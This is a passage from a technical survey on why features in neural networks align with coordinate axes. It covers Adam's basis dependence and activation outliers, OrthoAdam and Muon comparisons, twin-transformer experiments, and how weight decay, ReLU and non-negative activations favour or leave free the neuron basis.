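The squaring causes the difference. Squaring (3, 1) and then rotating by 45° gives (5.66, 7.07), but rotating first and then squaring gives (2, 8). The sum of the squares is 10 in either basis. Singh uses this in a control called scalar-Adam, which divides every weight's update by one shared number and is therefore equivariant to rotation. Ordinary Adam is equivariant only to reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, the same group as tanh. Singh also proves that no optimiser can be equivariant to rotation if it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry without using past gradients.

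Muon, a newer optimiser, operates on whole matrices. It factors the running average of a weight matrix's gradient into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and steps along UVᵀ, which sets all non-zero singular values to 1. If a rotation Q acts on the layer's output, the gradient becomes QUΣVᵀ and the step becomes QUVᵀ, so the step rotates in the same way. The same holds for the layer's input. Unlike gradient descent, Muon doesn't commute with rotations that mix arbitrary entries of the matrix, but those rotations don't correspond to rotating an activation vector.

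Adam's axes are also axes of the residual stream, because each coordinate of the stream has its own row in every matrix that writes to it and its own column in every matrix that reads from it. This establishes the weak form of the claim for Adam. It doesn't explain the outliers, and the first step even seems to work against them, since a step along (1, 1) changes the coordinates equally. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) split the growth of kurtosis during training into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that the higher-order terms drive it, consistent with their observation that lower learning rates produce smaller outliers. They leave a theory that would predict outliers to future work, so the evidence linking Adam to outliers is experimental.

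### Whether Adam benefits from its axes

The choice of axes can change what a network learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied points in a plane, with one class in a cluster on the left and the second class in two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. A small ReLU network trained by gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam found a bent one closer to the best. After a rotation of the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. Their proof covers a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of the current gradient, and their experiments with full Adam were consistent with it.

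Transformers also seem to benefit from the stored basis. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained them less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, though some structured rotations preserved or even improved performance. A random rotation of the whole space mixes unrelated weights, so the result doesn't imply that Adam needs the particular axes of the residual stream.

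### Excluding other causes of the outliers

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam only after testing two other explanations. One was LayerNorm, which they ruled out with the single-gain RMSNorm model described earlier.

The second was rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose some of the small number's digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large features on their own coordinates. If the trained model had depended on this separation, a rotation would have harmed it, but its loss hardly changed. Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size.

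To test it, the researchers trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all the layers. Each layer's output was rotated before entering the stream, and the next layer reversed the rotation when reading. Apart from rounding, the layers therefore receive the same numbers as in an ordinary model, while the stream holds them in a different basis. The activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream, but in the basis the layers used, the outliers were about as heavy as before. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the layers compute and Adam updates their stored weights, and rounding in the stream cannot explain them.

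Another model had a different random rotation at every point where a layer read from the stream or wrote to it, so no two layers shared their axes. Its stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, and even in the layers' own coordinates only small outliers remained, mostly in early layers. A single layer can thus produce small outliers, but large ones need many layers that share the same coordinates. The model reached the same loss as the ordinary model, so it can apparently do without large outliers.

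Elhage and colleagues attributed the alignment to Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by elimination. Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the basis, but they hadn't trained a model with a different optimiser, and they allowed that the cause might be a mechanism nobody had identified.

### Changing the optimiser

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) carried out this missing test in *From Attention to Activation*, training versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and a single normalisation gain. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small random batches of data. RMSProp divides by √V, as Adam does, but uses no running average of the gradient itself.

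| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. The one with momentum ended with a lower perplexity than the Adam model, so its lack of outliers can't mean that it had learned less. The contrast also appears in a language model with only 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

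However, SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes. Singh separated two of these differences in a task of recovering a matrix from partial measurements. Adam's error was 0.57 and scalar-Adam's was 0.20. A version that kept different step sizes for different rows of the matrix, but was equivariant to the relevant rotation, had an error of 0.46. Adam's dependence on the basis therefore explained only about 30% of the gap. A cleaner test of how this dependence contributes to outliers keeps Adam's rule and changes only the coordinates it operates in.

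Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam does this with a fixed random rotation Q for each model parameter, such as a weight matrix.

1. Compute the gradient g as usual and rotate it to Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages and compute its step in the rotated coordinates.
3. Rotate the step back with Qᵀ and apply it to the weights.

OrthoAdam isn't equivariant, because it still squares individual coordinates. But its axes are random and differ from one weight matrix to the next, much as in the model with independent rotations. Training with OrthoAdam ran for as many steps as with Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity, but the outliers disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with SGD that the coordinates Adam uses matter.

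He and colleagues found the same with rotations that the optimiser derives from the gradients. Their comparison used SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates that suit the current gradients and updates those coordinates during training. In a standard transformer with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. (Their measure first averages each coordinate's squared activations over many inputs. Its minimum is 1, and its values are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.)

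### Separating OrthoAdam from the change to attention

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token of each text, where the outliers are most extreme, and from 352 to 3.0 for the other tokens. However, this model used both OrthoAdam and a new form of softmax, while the baseline used neither.

Ordinary softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. In that case, the head tends to attend to the first token, which is visible to every later token. Kaul and colleagues use softmax-1, which adds 1 to softmax's denominator so that a head can give almost no attention to anything. If a head's two scores are both −5, ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.007.

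They tested the two changes separately only in smaller models. The table gives the kurtosis for two designs with about 130 million parameters each.

| Changes | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

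In GPT-2, softmax-1 reduced the outliers at the first token and OrthoAdam reduced those at the other tokens, but removing nearly all of them required both. In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam made almost no difference on its own but a large one when combined with softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues describe the attention to the first token and the outliers as unrelated phenomena, but the Llama 2 results suggest that their causes interact. The results also show that the optimiser did not cause the whole fall from 1,657 to 3.1.

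### Normalisation layers as a second cause

OrthoAdam also failed when the normalisation layers had a separate gain for each coordinate. With softmax-1 in place, kurtosis in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 was 3.0 with a single gain and 381 with separate gains. Ordinary Adam with separate gains produced 230. Adam therefore creates outliers even when normalisation favours no axis, and separate gains can create them even when Adam's axes are random.

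He et al. showed that normalisation matters even without learned gains. They built a transformer block that omits the usual normalisation layers and keeps training stable by other means. In models with seven billion parameters trained with a standard form of Adam, kurtosis averaged over the layers exceeded 600 with the ordinary block but stayed below 10 with the new one, at a similar loss. They conclude that extreme outliers arise from an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that, like Adam, adapt the step size for each coordinate.

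An identity they derive suggests how the two could interact. Let the rows of a matrix X be the activation vectors for different inputs. The entries of XXᵀ compare pairs of inputs, and those of XᵀX compare pairs of coordinates, but the squared entries of both matrices have the same sum. If a layer gives similar vectors for all inputs, the first sum is large, so the second must be too. This requires either a few coordinates with huge values or many moderate coordinates that vary together.

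For example, if two inputs both give the vector (2, 0), the entries of XᵀX are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 64. If both give (1.41, 1.41), a rotation of the same vector, all four entries are 4, and their squares again sum to 64. Only the first case has an outlier. The architecture could therefore determine how much the inputs' vectors have in common, while the optimiser's coordinates influence whether this common part lies on an axis. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar vectors, with an average correlation above 0.8. The identity is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a layer could satisfy the identity without having any outliers.

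### Outliers in models trained with Muon

If Adam's axes cause outliers, Muon should reduce those outliers. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 |
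| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 |
| Muon throughout | 361 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the model | 0.04 | 41.4 |

The second row matters most for current models. The embeddings are the vectors that start the residual stream, one for each token in the vocabulary. Training only the embeddings with Adam, and the other matrices with Muon, preserved most of the outliers. Every layer adds its output to the stream in the same coordinates as the embeddings, so one Adam-trained matrix may be able to set the axes for the whole stream.

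The two changes in the last row are a single normalisation gain and a pair of learned matrices, one between the embeddings and the stream and the other before the output. The first matrix can spread large values over many coordinates before they reach the layers. With only one change applied, excess kurtosis was 67 for one and 703 for the other. Park and colleagues then trained the full design on a trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers.

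Their outlier-free model still directed much of its attention to a few particular tokens, so this pattern can occur without extreme activations. That limits how far the softmax-1 results generalise. The pattern may encourage outliers in models trained with Adam and be harmless in other models.

Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers typically combine Muon with Adam for embeddings and biases. This is the setup that preserved most outliers, so a model trained with Muon may still have special axes in its residual stream.

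Other comparisons found smaller effects in the same direction. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared six optimisers in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the models trained with Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation. The difference almost vanishes in fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis for Muon on four of eight tasks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and equal kurtosis on two. This may be because outliers form during the original training and a brief change of optimiser cannot remove them.

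Ruan and colleagues found that activations spread more evenly over perpendicular directions in models trained with Muon than in those trained with Adam. Their measure, effective rank, depends only on singular values, which a rotation leaves unchanged. It therefore reflects how many directions a model uses but gives no evidence about whether those directions are coordinate axes.

### Twin transformers

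The outliers occur in the residual stream, but Adam also depends on the coordinates inside attention heads. Singh tested this with pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function. He rotated the query and key matrices of every head in one model of each pair, using the same rotation for both matrices so that the attention scores didn't change. Both models then trained on the same data in the same order. An equivariant optimiser should keep their outputs identical throughout training.

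Rounding errors alone can make two runs diverge, so Singh also trained "noise twins", whose weights differed by random changes of about 10⁻⁷ instead of by a rotation. The models had two layers with four heads each and learned addition modulo 47. They had no biases and no normalisation of queries and keys, so the symmetry was exact. The table gives the distance between the twins' outputs relative to the outputs' size.

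| Optimiser | Difference at the start | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | rotation | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.77 |
| Adam | noise | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SGD | rotation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Muon | rotation | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 |
| Muon | noise | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.87 |

After one step with Adam, the rotated twins were already about 12,000 times as far apart as the noise twins. By the end, the rotated twins' products W_QᵀW_K, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56% on average. A rotation inside the heads leaves these products unchanged, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, not just the same patterns in different coordinates. With SGD, the twins never moved further apart than rounding would explain.

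The Muon results show why the noise twins are necessary. Muon's rotated twins ended even further apart than Adam's, but so did its noise twins, which indicates numerical instability rather than dependence on the basis.

The twins trained with Adam reached different solutions that performed about equally well. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, though the models got only about 40% of unseen sums right. In a test on ordinary text, their losses were 1.579 and 1.585. The difference between the solutions shows that Adam's result depends on the stored basis inside a head, but it doesn't show that features end up on those axes. The images that Ghiasi and colleagues generated for query, key and value coordinates gave no sign of such alignment in a vision transformer.

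### Large coordinates need not be features

Nearly all the evidence that Adam is a cause of the alignment concerns the size of activations. Kaul and colleagues found that outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input. They suspect that these coordinates are an artefact of the optimiser and correspond to no meaningful feature. The identity discussed above is consistent with this suspicion, because it links high kurtosis to what different inputs have in common.

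Kaul and colleagues found that a model's largest weights are those that act on the outlier coordinates, such as the rows of the output matrices that write to them. Adam must have given these weights relatively large updates during training. Those updates explain why the weights are large, but not why a network would need the outlier coordinates. Park and colleagues' models without outliers scored about as well as those with them.

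Engineers worry about outliers mainly because they make it harder to store activations with few digits. But *Beyond Outliers* reports that two measures of outlier size, kurtosis and the ratio of the largest activation to a typical one, did not predict how much such storage degraded models trained with different optimisers.

Besides creating outliers, Adam might also align meaningful features with axes. De Varda and colleagues found that stored axes have a slight advantage over random ones in language models, which would be consistent with this. One could check by running their concept tests on models that differ only in whether they were trained with Adam or OrthoAdam. If the advantage disappeared with OrthoAdam, Adam would be its cause.

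### Why Adam complicates claims about attention

Most transformers are trained with Adam or a close relative, so finding special coordinates in a trained transformer does not show that attention caused them. Adam singles out the residual coordinates that every head's output matrix writes to, and it also adapts each stored coordinate of the queries, keys and values separately. Comparisons with convolutional networks have the same problem when the optimisers differ, for example when comparing AlexNet, which was trained with SGD, to a transformer trained with Adam.

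An equivariant optimiser would remove the confusion. Suppose a head has neither rotary embeddings nor separate gains, its initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and training is equivariant. Training is then as likely to produce any rotated version of a head as the head itself. Some runs might put a feature on a coordinate by chance, but attention could not do so systematically. A consistent preference for axes in such a head would have to come from something that breaks the symmetry during training.

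In feedforward layers, Adam and the activation function single out the same neuron axes, so their effects are harder to separate. Bird's autoencoders show that an activation function can gather activations along its axes without Adam. The circuits of Arora and colleagues hint at the relative strength of the two effects. Llama 3.1 was presumably trained with Adam, which would have singled out the coordinates of the feedforward layers' outputs as well as the neurons. But only the neurons pass through an activation function, and circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. If Adam alone were enough to put useful features on single coordinates, the circuits made of output coordinates should have been much smaller than they were.

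## Weight decay: when it leaves the basis free and when it favours the axes

Adam uses the square of each gradient entry separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Weight decay, by contrast, usually adds λ‖W‖² to the loss for every weight matrix W, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets the strength. A rotation leaves this sum unchanged, just as it left the sum of squares unchanged for the gradient (3, 1) in the earlier example.

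When two neighbouring layers absorb a rotation, as in the earlier constructions, the network computes the same function with the same penalty. Weight decay alone therefore does not favour one orientation over another.

Weight decay can depend on the basis when it is used with Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √V like any other gradient, so the pull towards zero differs from weight to weight. AdamW, a common variant, instead shrinks all weights by the same factor at each step, which commutes with rotation.

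### Fewer dimensions but no axes

The effect of the penalty is easiest to calculate in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix, W₁, and reconstructs it with another, W₂. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues worked out all the solutions in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019). Without a penalty, any invertible change of basis between the two matrices leaves the loss unchanged, as in every linear network. Penalizing both matrices equally restricts these changes to rotations.

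With a single input and a single neuron, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 reconstructs the data perfectly. If the squared data values sum to 4, weight decay with λ = 1 leaves only two solutions, w₁ = w₂ = 0.87 and w₁ = w₂ = −0.87. Weight decay therefore fixes the scale of the weights but not their sign, and flipping the sign is the only form rotation takes in one dimension.

In more dimensions, the solution depends on the data's principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If the data have a total squared size of σᵢ² along direction i, the autoencoder scales them along that direction by 1 − λ/σᵢ², or drops the direction if σᵢ² is below λ. For squared sizes of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a λ of 0.5, the factors are 0.875, 0.5 and 0. The penalty removes the weakest direction, but two neurons are enough to represent the other two, and they can do so in any rotation.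 A singular value decomposition of W₂ recovers the principal directions, while single neurons generally represent mixtures of them.

Queries and keys behave similarly because they are also multiplied together with no elementwise function in between. If a head's query and key matrices are both the 2×2 identity, their penalty is 4. The shear from the earlier two-token example raises it to 6, and a rotation leaves it at 4. Weight decay thus reduces the free changes of basis inside a head from all invertible matrices to rotations.

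Weight decay also favours heads that compare tokens along few directions. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues note in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) that the squared penalty on a linear network with L layers amounts to a penalty on the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L. For two layers, the smallest possible penalty is twice the sum of the singular values. A product W_QᵀW_K with singular values of 1 and 1 therefore has a minimum penalty of 4, while one with the same Frobenius norm but singular values of 1.41 and 0 has a minimum of 2.83. This favours low rank, but the remaining directions need not align with any coordinate axis. Weight decay also can't explain why Singh's rotated twin models diverged under Adam, because he trained them without any explicit penalty.

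### Penalties that depend on the basis

Weight decay favours the axes when it penalises some neurons more than others. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each neuron of a linear autoencoder its own penalty strength, λ₁ < λ₂ < …. Suppose the encoder weights of two neurons are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 0.9 and 0.5, and the strengths are 0.1 and 0.2. The encoder's penalty is then 0.19. A rotation by 45 degrees gives both neurons a squared length of 0.7 and raises the penalty to 0.21, and exchanging the two neurons' weights raises it to 0.23. With equal strengths, all three arrangements would have the same penalty.

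Bao and colleagues proved that at every minimum each neuron holds one principal direction, with the strongest direction in the least penalised neuron. But gradient descent reaches this solution very slowly. It soon finds the subspace that the principal directions span, then has to rotate within it. The training loss is nearly flat along this rotation, so it barely shows that the rotation is unfinished. The rotation is slower when the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature is larger. By their formula, this ratio is at least 583 for ten directions with variances of 10, 9, … and 1, even with the best choice of penalty strengths. For twenty directions with variances from 20 down to 1, it is at least 6,173.

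Ordinary weight decay applies the same strength to every entry of a matrix, so it has no such effect. Moreover, principal directions are the directions of greatest variance, which need not be features anyone would name.

A more common alternative is to penalise the sum of absolute values instead of squares. The penalty is then 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation to (0.71, 0.71), so this penalty favours the axes. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) states that all penalties except the squared one break rotational symmetry. This is true of penalties that sum a function of each weight, but breaking the symmetry doesn't always favour the axes. A penalty on fourth powers is 1 for the weights on the axis and 0.5 for the rotated ones, so it favours the diagonal.

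Even the absolute-value penalty can favour mixtures when it acts on activations, depending on how the features are distributed. Take two independent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1. If each has its own neuron, the average sum of absolute activations is 1. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees, so that each neuron mixes both variables, lowers it to 0.94. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) found that neither this penalty nor an absolute-value penalty on the weights separated independent variables into different neurons. The activation penalty did separate categories, of which only one is present at a time. With two such categories, the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and rotating them raises the penalty, as it does for weights.

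### What ReLU changes

ReLU rules out rotations of the neurons, but each neuron can still be rescaled. Let wᵢ be the input weights of neuron i and uᵢ its output weights. Multiplying wᵢ by a positive number c and dividing uᵢ by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes the neuron's weight-decay penalty to c²‖wᵢ‖² + ‖uᵢ‖²/c². The minimum over c is 2‖wᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖. If wᵢ has length 4 and uᵢ has length 1, the penalty is 17, and halving wᵢ while doubling uᵢ reduces it to the minimum of 8.

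With every neuron at its best scale, the penalty on a network with one hidden layer is

2 Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖.

Each neuron now adds an unsquared amount to the penalty, much as each weight does under an absolute-value penalty, which favours using few neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, of length 1, but write to different outputs, with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their combined penalty is 4. A single neuron with the same input weights and output weights (1, 1) produces the same outputs with a penalty of 2.83.

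But the total penalty is the same for one neuron as for several exact copies that share its output. The penalty limits the number of different neurons. Jacot and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can reach any local minimum of the penalised loss with at most N(N + 1) neurons per layer, where N is the number of training examples. That is about a million neurons for 1,000 examples, so the guarantee is of little use for ordinary networks, although far fewer neurons were enough on MNIST. In a network trained on 42 images of three digits, the 50 neurons in each hidden layer lined up along three rays, so neurons on the same ray had proportional activations.

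Using fewer neurons does not always minimise the weight penalty. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task with four input points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. A third input coordinate also separates the classes, since it is Δ for one and −Δ for the other. Networks use two neurons that respond to the third coordinate when Δ is large, and four neurons, one per corner, when it is small. Whittington and Dorrell show that penalising energy use can explain the switch. With corners at ±1, outputs of ±1 and no biases, the sum of ‖wᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖ is 2/Δ for the two neurons and about 2.8 for four that ignore the third coordinate. The two-neuron sum is therefore smaller at Δ = 1, where it is 2, but larger at Δ = 0.1, where it is 20.

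This preference is for neuron axes only because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It also doesn't guarantee that each surviving neuron represents only one feature. If a network has many features and the penalty grows with each distinct neuron it uses, sharing neurons between features may incur a smaller penalty than giving each feature its own.

### Filters that switch off

Convolutional networks show a related effect on whole channels. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that many filters become inactive during training, even without a penalty designed to remove them. This happened in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and either weight decay or a squared penalty in the loss. Removing the inactive filters made the networks faster, and the results were at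 least as good as those of some dedicated pruning methods.

The pattern depends on the basis. If half of a layer's channels are always zero, a random rotation would spread the other half's activity over all of them. But weight decay is only one of the four parts of the recipe, and the other three all treat each channel separately.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), traces part of the effect to selective features, which respond to few inputs. These features emerge during training and then disappear. One possible reason is that Adam divides each update by √V. Suppose one filter receives a gradient of size 1 at every step and a selective filter receives one only at every hundredth step. Then √V is about 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If the squared penalty is part of the loss, Adam pulls the selective filter's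 weights towards zero ten times as fast, although the data produce a gradient for them only a hundredth as often.

This counts against the idea that weight decay gives each concept its own channel. A channel devoted to one rare concept is selective, and selective channels are the most at risk. A channel that combines several rare concepts would receive gradients more often.

### The cost of keeping activations non-negative

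Squared activations provide a more direct argument for alignment. Whittington and colleagues start from the facts that biological neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. They measure this energy by the average sum of squared activations.

Suppose two independent variables are each uniform between 0 and 1. If each has its own neuron, the average squared activation is 1/3 per neuron, or 0.667 in total. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron holds the sum of the variables divided by √2, which is never negative. The other holds their difference divided by √2, which ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so it needs a constant of 0.71 added to keep it nonnegative. Both neurons then have a mean of 0.71 and a variance of 1/12, which raises the total average squared activation to 1.167.

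The rotation leaves the total variance at 1/6, so all of the extra energy comes from the higher means. The means are higher because the mixed code's second neuron must stay non-negative even when the first variable is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum. If activations could be negative, the network's constants could be set to make both means zero, and the energy would be 1/6 in every orientation.

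The general result covers independent variables that each have variance σ² and range from −a to a around their means. The neurons must be linear functions of these variables, with mixing weights Mⱼₖ and the smallest constants that keep them non-negative. If the total variance C is fixed, the energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The second term is zero only if no neuron mixes two variables. In the example, a is ½, σ² is 1/12 and C is 1/6, so the first term is 0.667 in both codes. The second term is 0 when the code is aligned with the axes and 0.5 after the rotation.

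In experiments with six independent variables, Whittington and colleagues combined three constraints: non-negative activations, a penalty on squared activations and a penalty on squared weights. The weight penalty stops the network from making its activations tiny and compensating with large output weights. In shallow linear networks, single neurons represented single variables only when all three constraints were present. Deep ReLU networks also separated the variables, but when the inputs were nonlinear functions of the variables, only the later layers did so.

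#### Where the argument fails

The variables need not be independent, but they must be able to take extreme values together. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for linear autoencoders and showed that whether variables get separate neurons depends on how widely their combinations of values spread. Suppose two variables fill a diamond instead of a square, with |e₁| + |e₂| never above 1. Separate neurons then need a constant of 1 each, but neurons turned by 45 degrees need only 0.71, so the mixed code has lower energy.

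A second limit is more serious for ReLU networks. The published version of the 2022 work also included a theorem for networks that have to reconstruct mixed data, but its proof contained an error. The corrected version requires the neurons to be linear functions of the variables and gives a counterexample without this condition. In the counterexample, u and v are the two original variables rotated by 45 degrees. Instead of adding a constant to u, a network can represent its positive and negative parts with two neurons, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), and do the same for v. The four neurons have a total energy of 0.667, half that of the best linear code, although each neuron mixes both original variables.

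Splitting the original variables in this way also gives an energy of 0.667, because the energy of the split code is u² + v², which a rotation doesn't change. So with two neurons per variable, energy no longer favours the axes. ReLU layers are often wide enough for this, so the theorem doesn't establish that their features align with the axes. The evidence for alignment in nonlinear networks is experimental.

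### A theorem for exactly enough neurons

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove alignment for a classifier that may be nonlinear, under a set of strong assumptions:

- The inputs are an invertible function of n hidden variables, none of them negative.
- Within each class, the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. All classes are equally frequent, and the product of the variables' means is the same for each.
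- The layer has exactly n neurons with non-negative activations, followed by a linear readout that predicts the class. The variables affect the class probabilities in n independent ways.
- Training reaches the lowest possible classification loss. Among the solutions with that loss and a fixed total variance C within classes, it selects the one with the smallest average squared activation.

The conclusion is that each neuron is a positive multiple of one hidden variable, and every hidden variable has a corresponding neuron. The proof has four steps.

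1. At the lowest loss, the network's class probabilities are exactly right. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the hidden variables z, and in the network it is a linear function of the activations. With n neurons and n variables, this forces the activations to be Az for an invertible matrix A.
2. If only one variable is non-zero, the activations are proportional to one column of A. Since they can't be negative, A has no negative entries.
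3. An exponential variable has a variance equal to its squared mean. The energy therefore works out as 2C plus a sum of products AⱼᵢAⱼₖ, each multiplied by a positive number, for every pair of variables i and k that share a neuron j.
4. None of these products is negative, so the minimum is 2C, and a diagonal A reaches it. At the minimum every product is zero, so each row of A has only one non-zero entry. Because A is invertible, each neuron has a different variable.

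Two variables, each with a mean of 1 within a class, illustrate the third step. When A is the identity, the code lies on the axes and has an energy of 4. If A instead has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the variance is the same but the energy is 5.92.

The first step removes the earlier theorem's assumption of linearity. It works because the layer has no spare neurons for splitting variables into positive and negative parts. It therefore requires exactly as many neurons as variables, which no one can arrange in a network trained on real data.

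#### The effect of weight decay in the experiment

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem on artificial data with five hidden variables and five ReLU neurons. They trained from ten starting points for up to a million updates and measured alignment with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs neurons with variables one to one.

| Weight decay | Runs reaching 0.90 | Median final correlation | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
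|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column includes only the runs that reached 0.90. In the runs without weight decay, a linear map could still recover the variables almost perfectly, so the weaker runs had kept the information but mixed it across neurons.

The result largely held when the variables were correlated, but weakened when some of their values were negative. With a correlation parameter of 0.5, the score was still 0.968. Flipping the sign of each variable with probability 0.1 reduced it to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049. Many real features have no lower bound at zero, so requiring non-negative variables is a substantial restriction.

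### Weight decay is not activation energy

The theorem minimises squared activations, but the experiment penalised squared weights. Zhou and Klindt suggest weight decay as one way to keep activations small, yet it can make them larger. If a neuron's input weights have length 1 and its output weights have length 4, doubling the input weights and halving the output weights lowers the penalty from 17 to 8. This also doubles the neuron's activations, which quadruples their squares.

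Weight decay could still lead to alignment by another route. Suppose for simplicity that one layer of weights computes the activations Az and the next layer recovers z with A⁻¹. The penalty is then ‖A‖² + ‖A⁻¹‖², and only rotations minimise it, as Kunin and colleagues point out. If A can't have negative entries, the only rotations left are those that reorder the neurons. The identity costs 4, while the mixed matrix in the previous example costs 27.5, mostly because its two rows point in similar directions, so the readout needs large weights to recover z. In this simplified case, non-negative activations and variables are enough to make a penalty that is otherwise unchanged by rotation favour the axes. The encoders in the experiment had several layers, so the calculation applies to them only loosely.

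One result fits neither explanation. With a weight decay of 0.03, networks whose neurons had no activation function, and could therefore be negative, still reached a correlation of 0.968. Rotating those neurons changes neither the loss nor the sum of squared weights, so something else must have aligned them with the axes. The most likely cause is Adam, which Zhou and Klindt used throughout. Repeating the experiment with gradient descent would show how much of the alignment in the table is also due to Adam.

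#### Too few neurons

The guarantee no longer holds when there are fewer neurons than hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder in this case is generally nonlinear, so no linear map can recover the variables from the activations. In experiments with eight variables and two to ten neurons, nonlinear encoders predicted the classes better than linear ones when there were fewer than eight neurons, and both were nearly perfect with eight or more.

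This is when superposition arises, as in the earlier code that stored fur, grass and water in two neurons. Weight decay cannot make up for the missing neurons, and it increases the penalty for using more neurons.

Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of alignment in real networks, though without varying weight decay. In four image models, neurons that scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability were more likely to have a close counterpart in another model. The relation was weaker in language models and not statistically significant in recordings from two monkeys.

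### Forcing most weights to zero

The number of non-zero weights in a layer depends on the basis, even without ReLU. The 4×4 identity matrix has four non-zero entries, and almost any rotation of it has 16. If a network is limited to a few non-zero weights, its layers therefore can't be rotated freely, whatever activation functions lie between them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies this constraint to language models throughout training. The researchers then searched for the smallest part of each model that could perform a given simple task. On average across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text. Disabling the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not adequately replace them.

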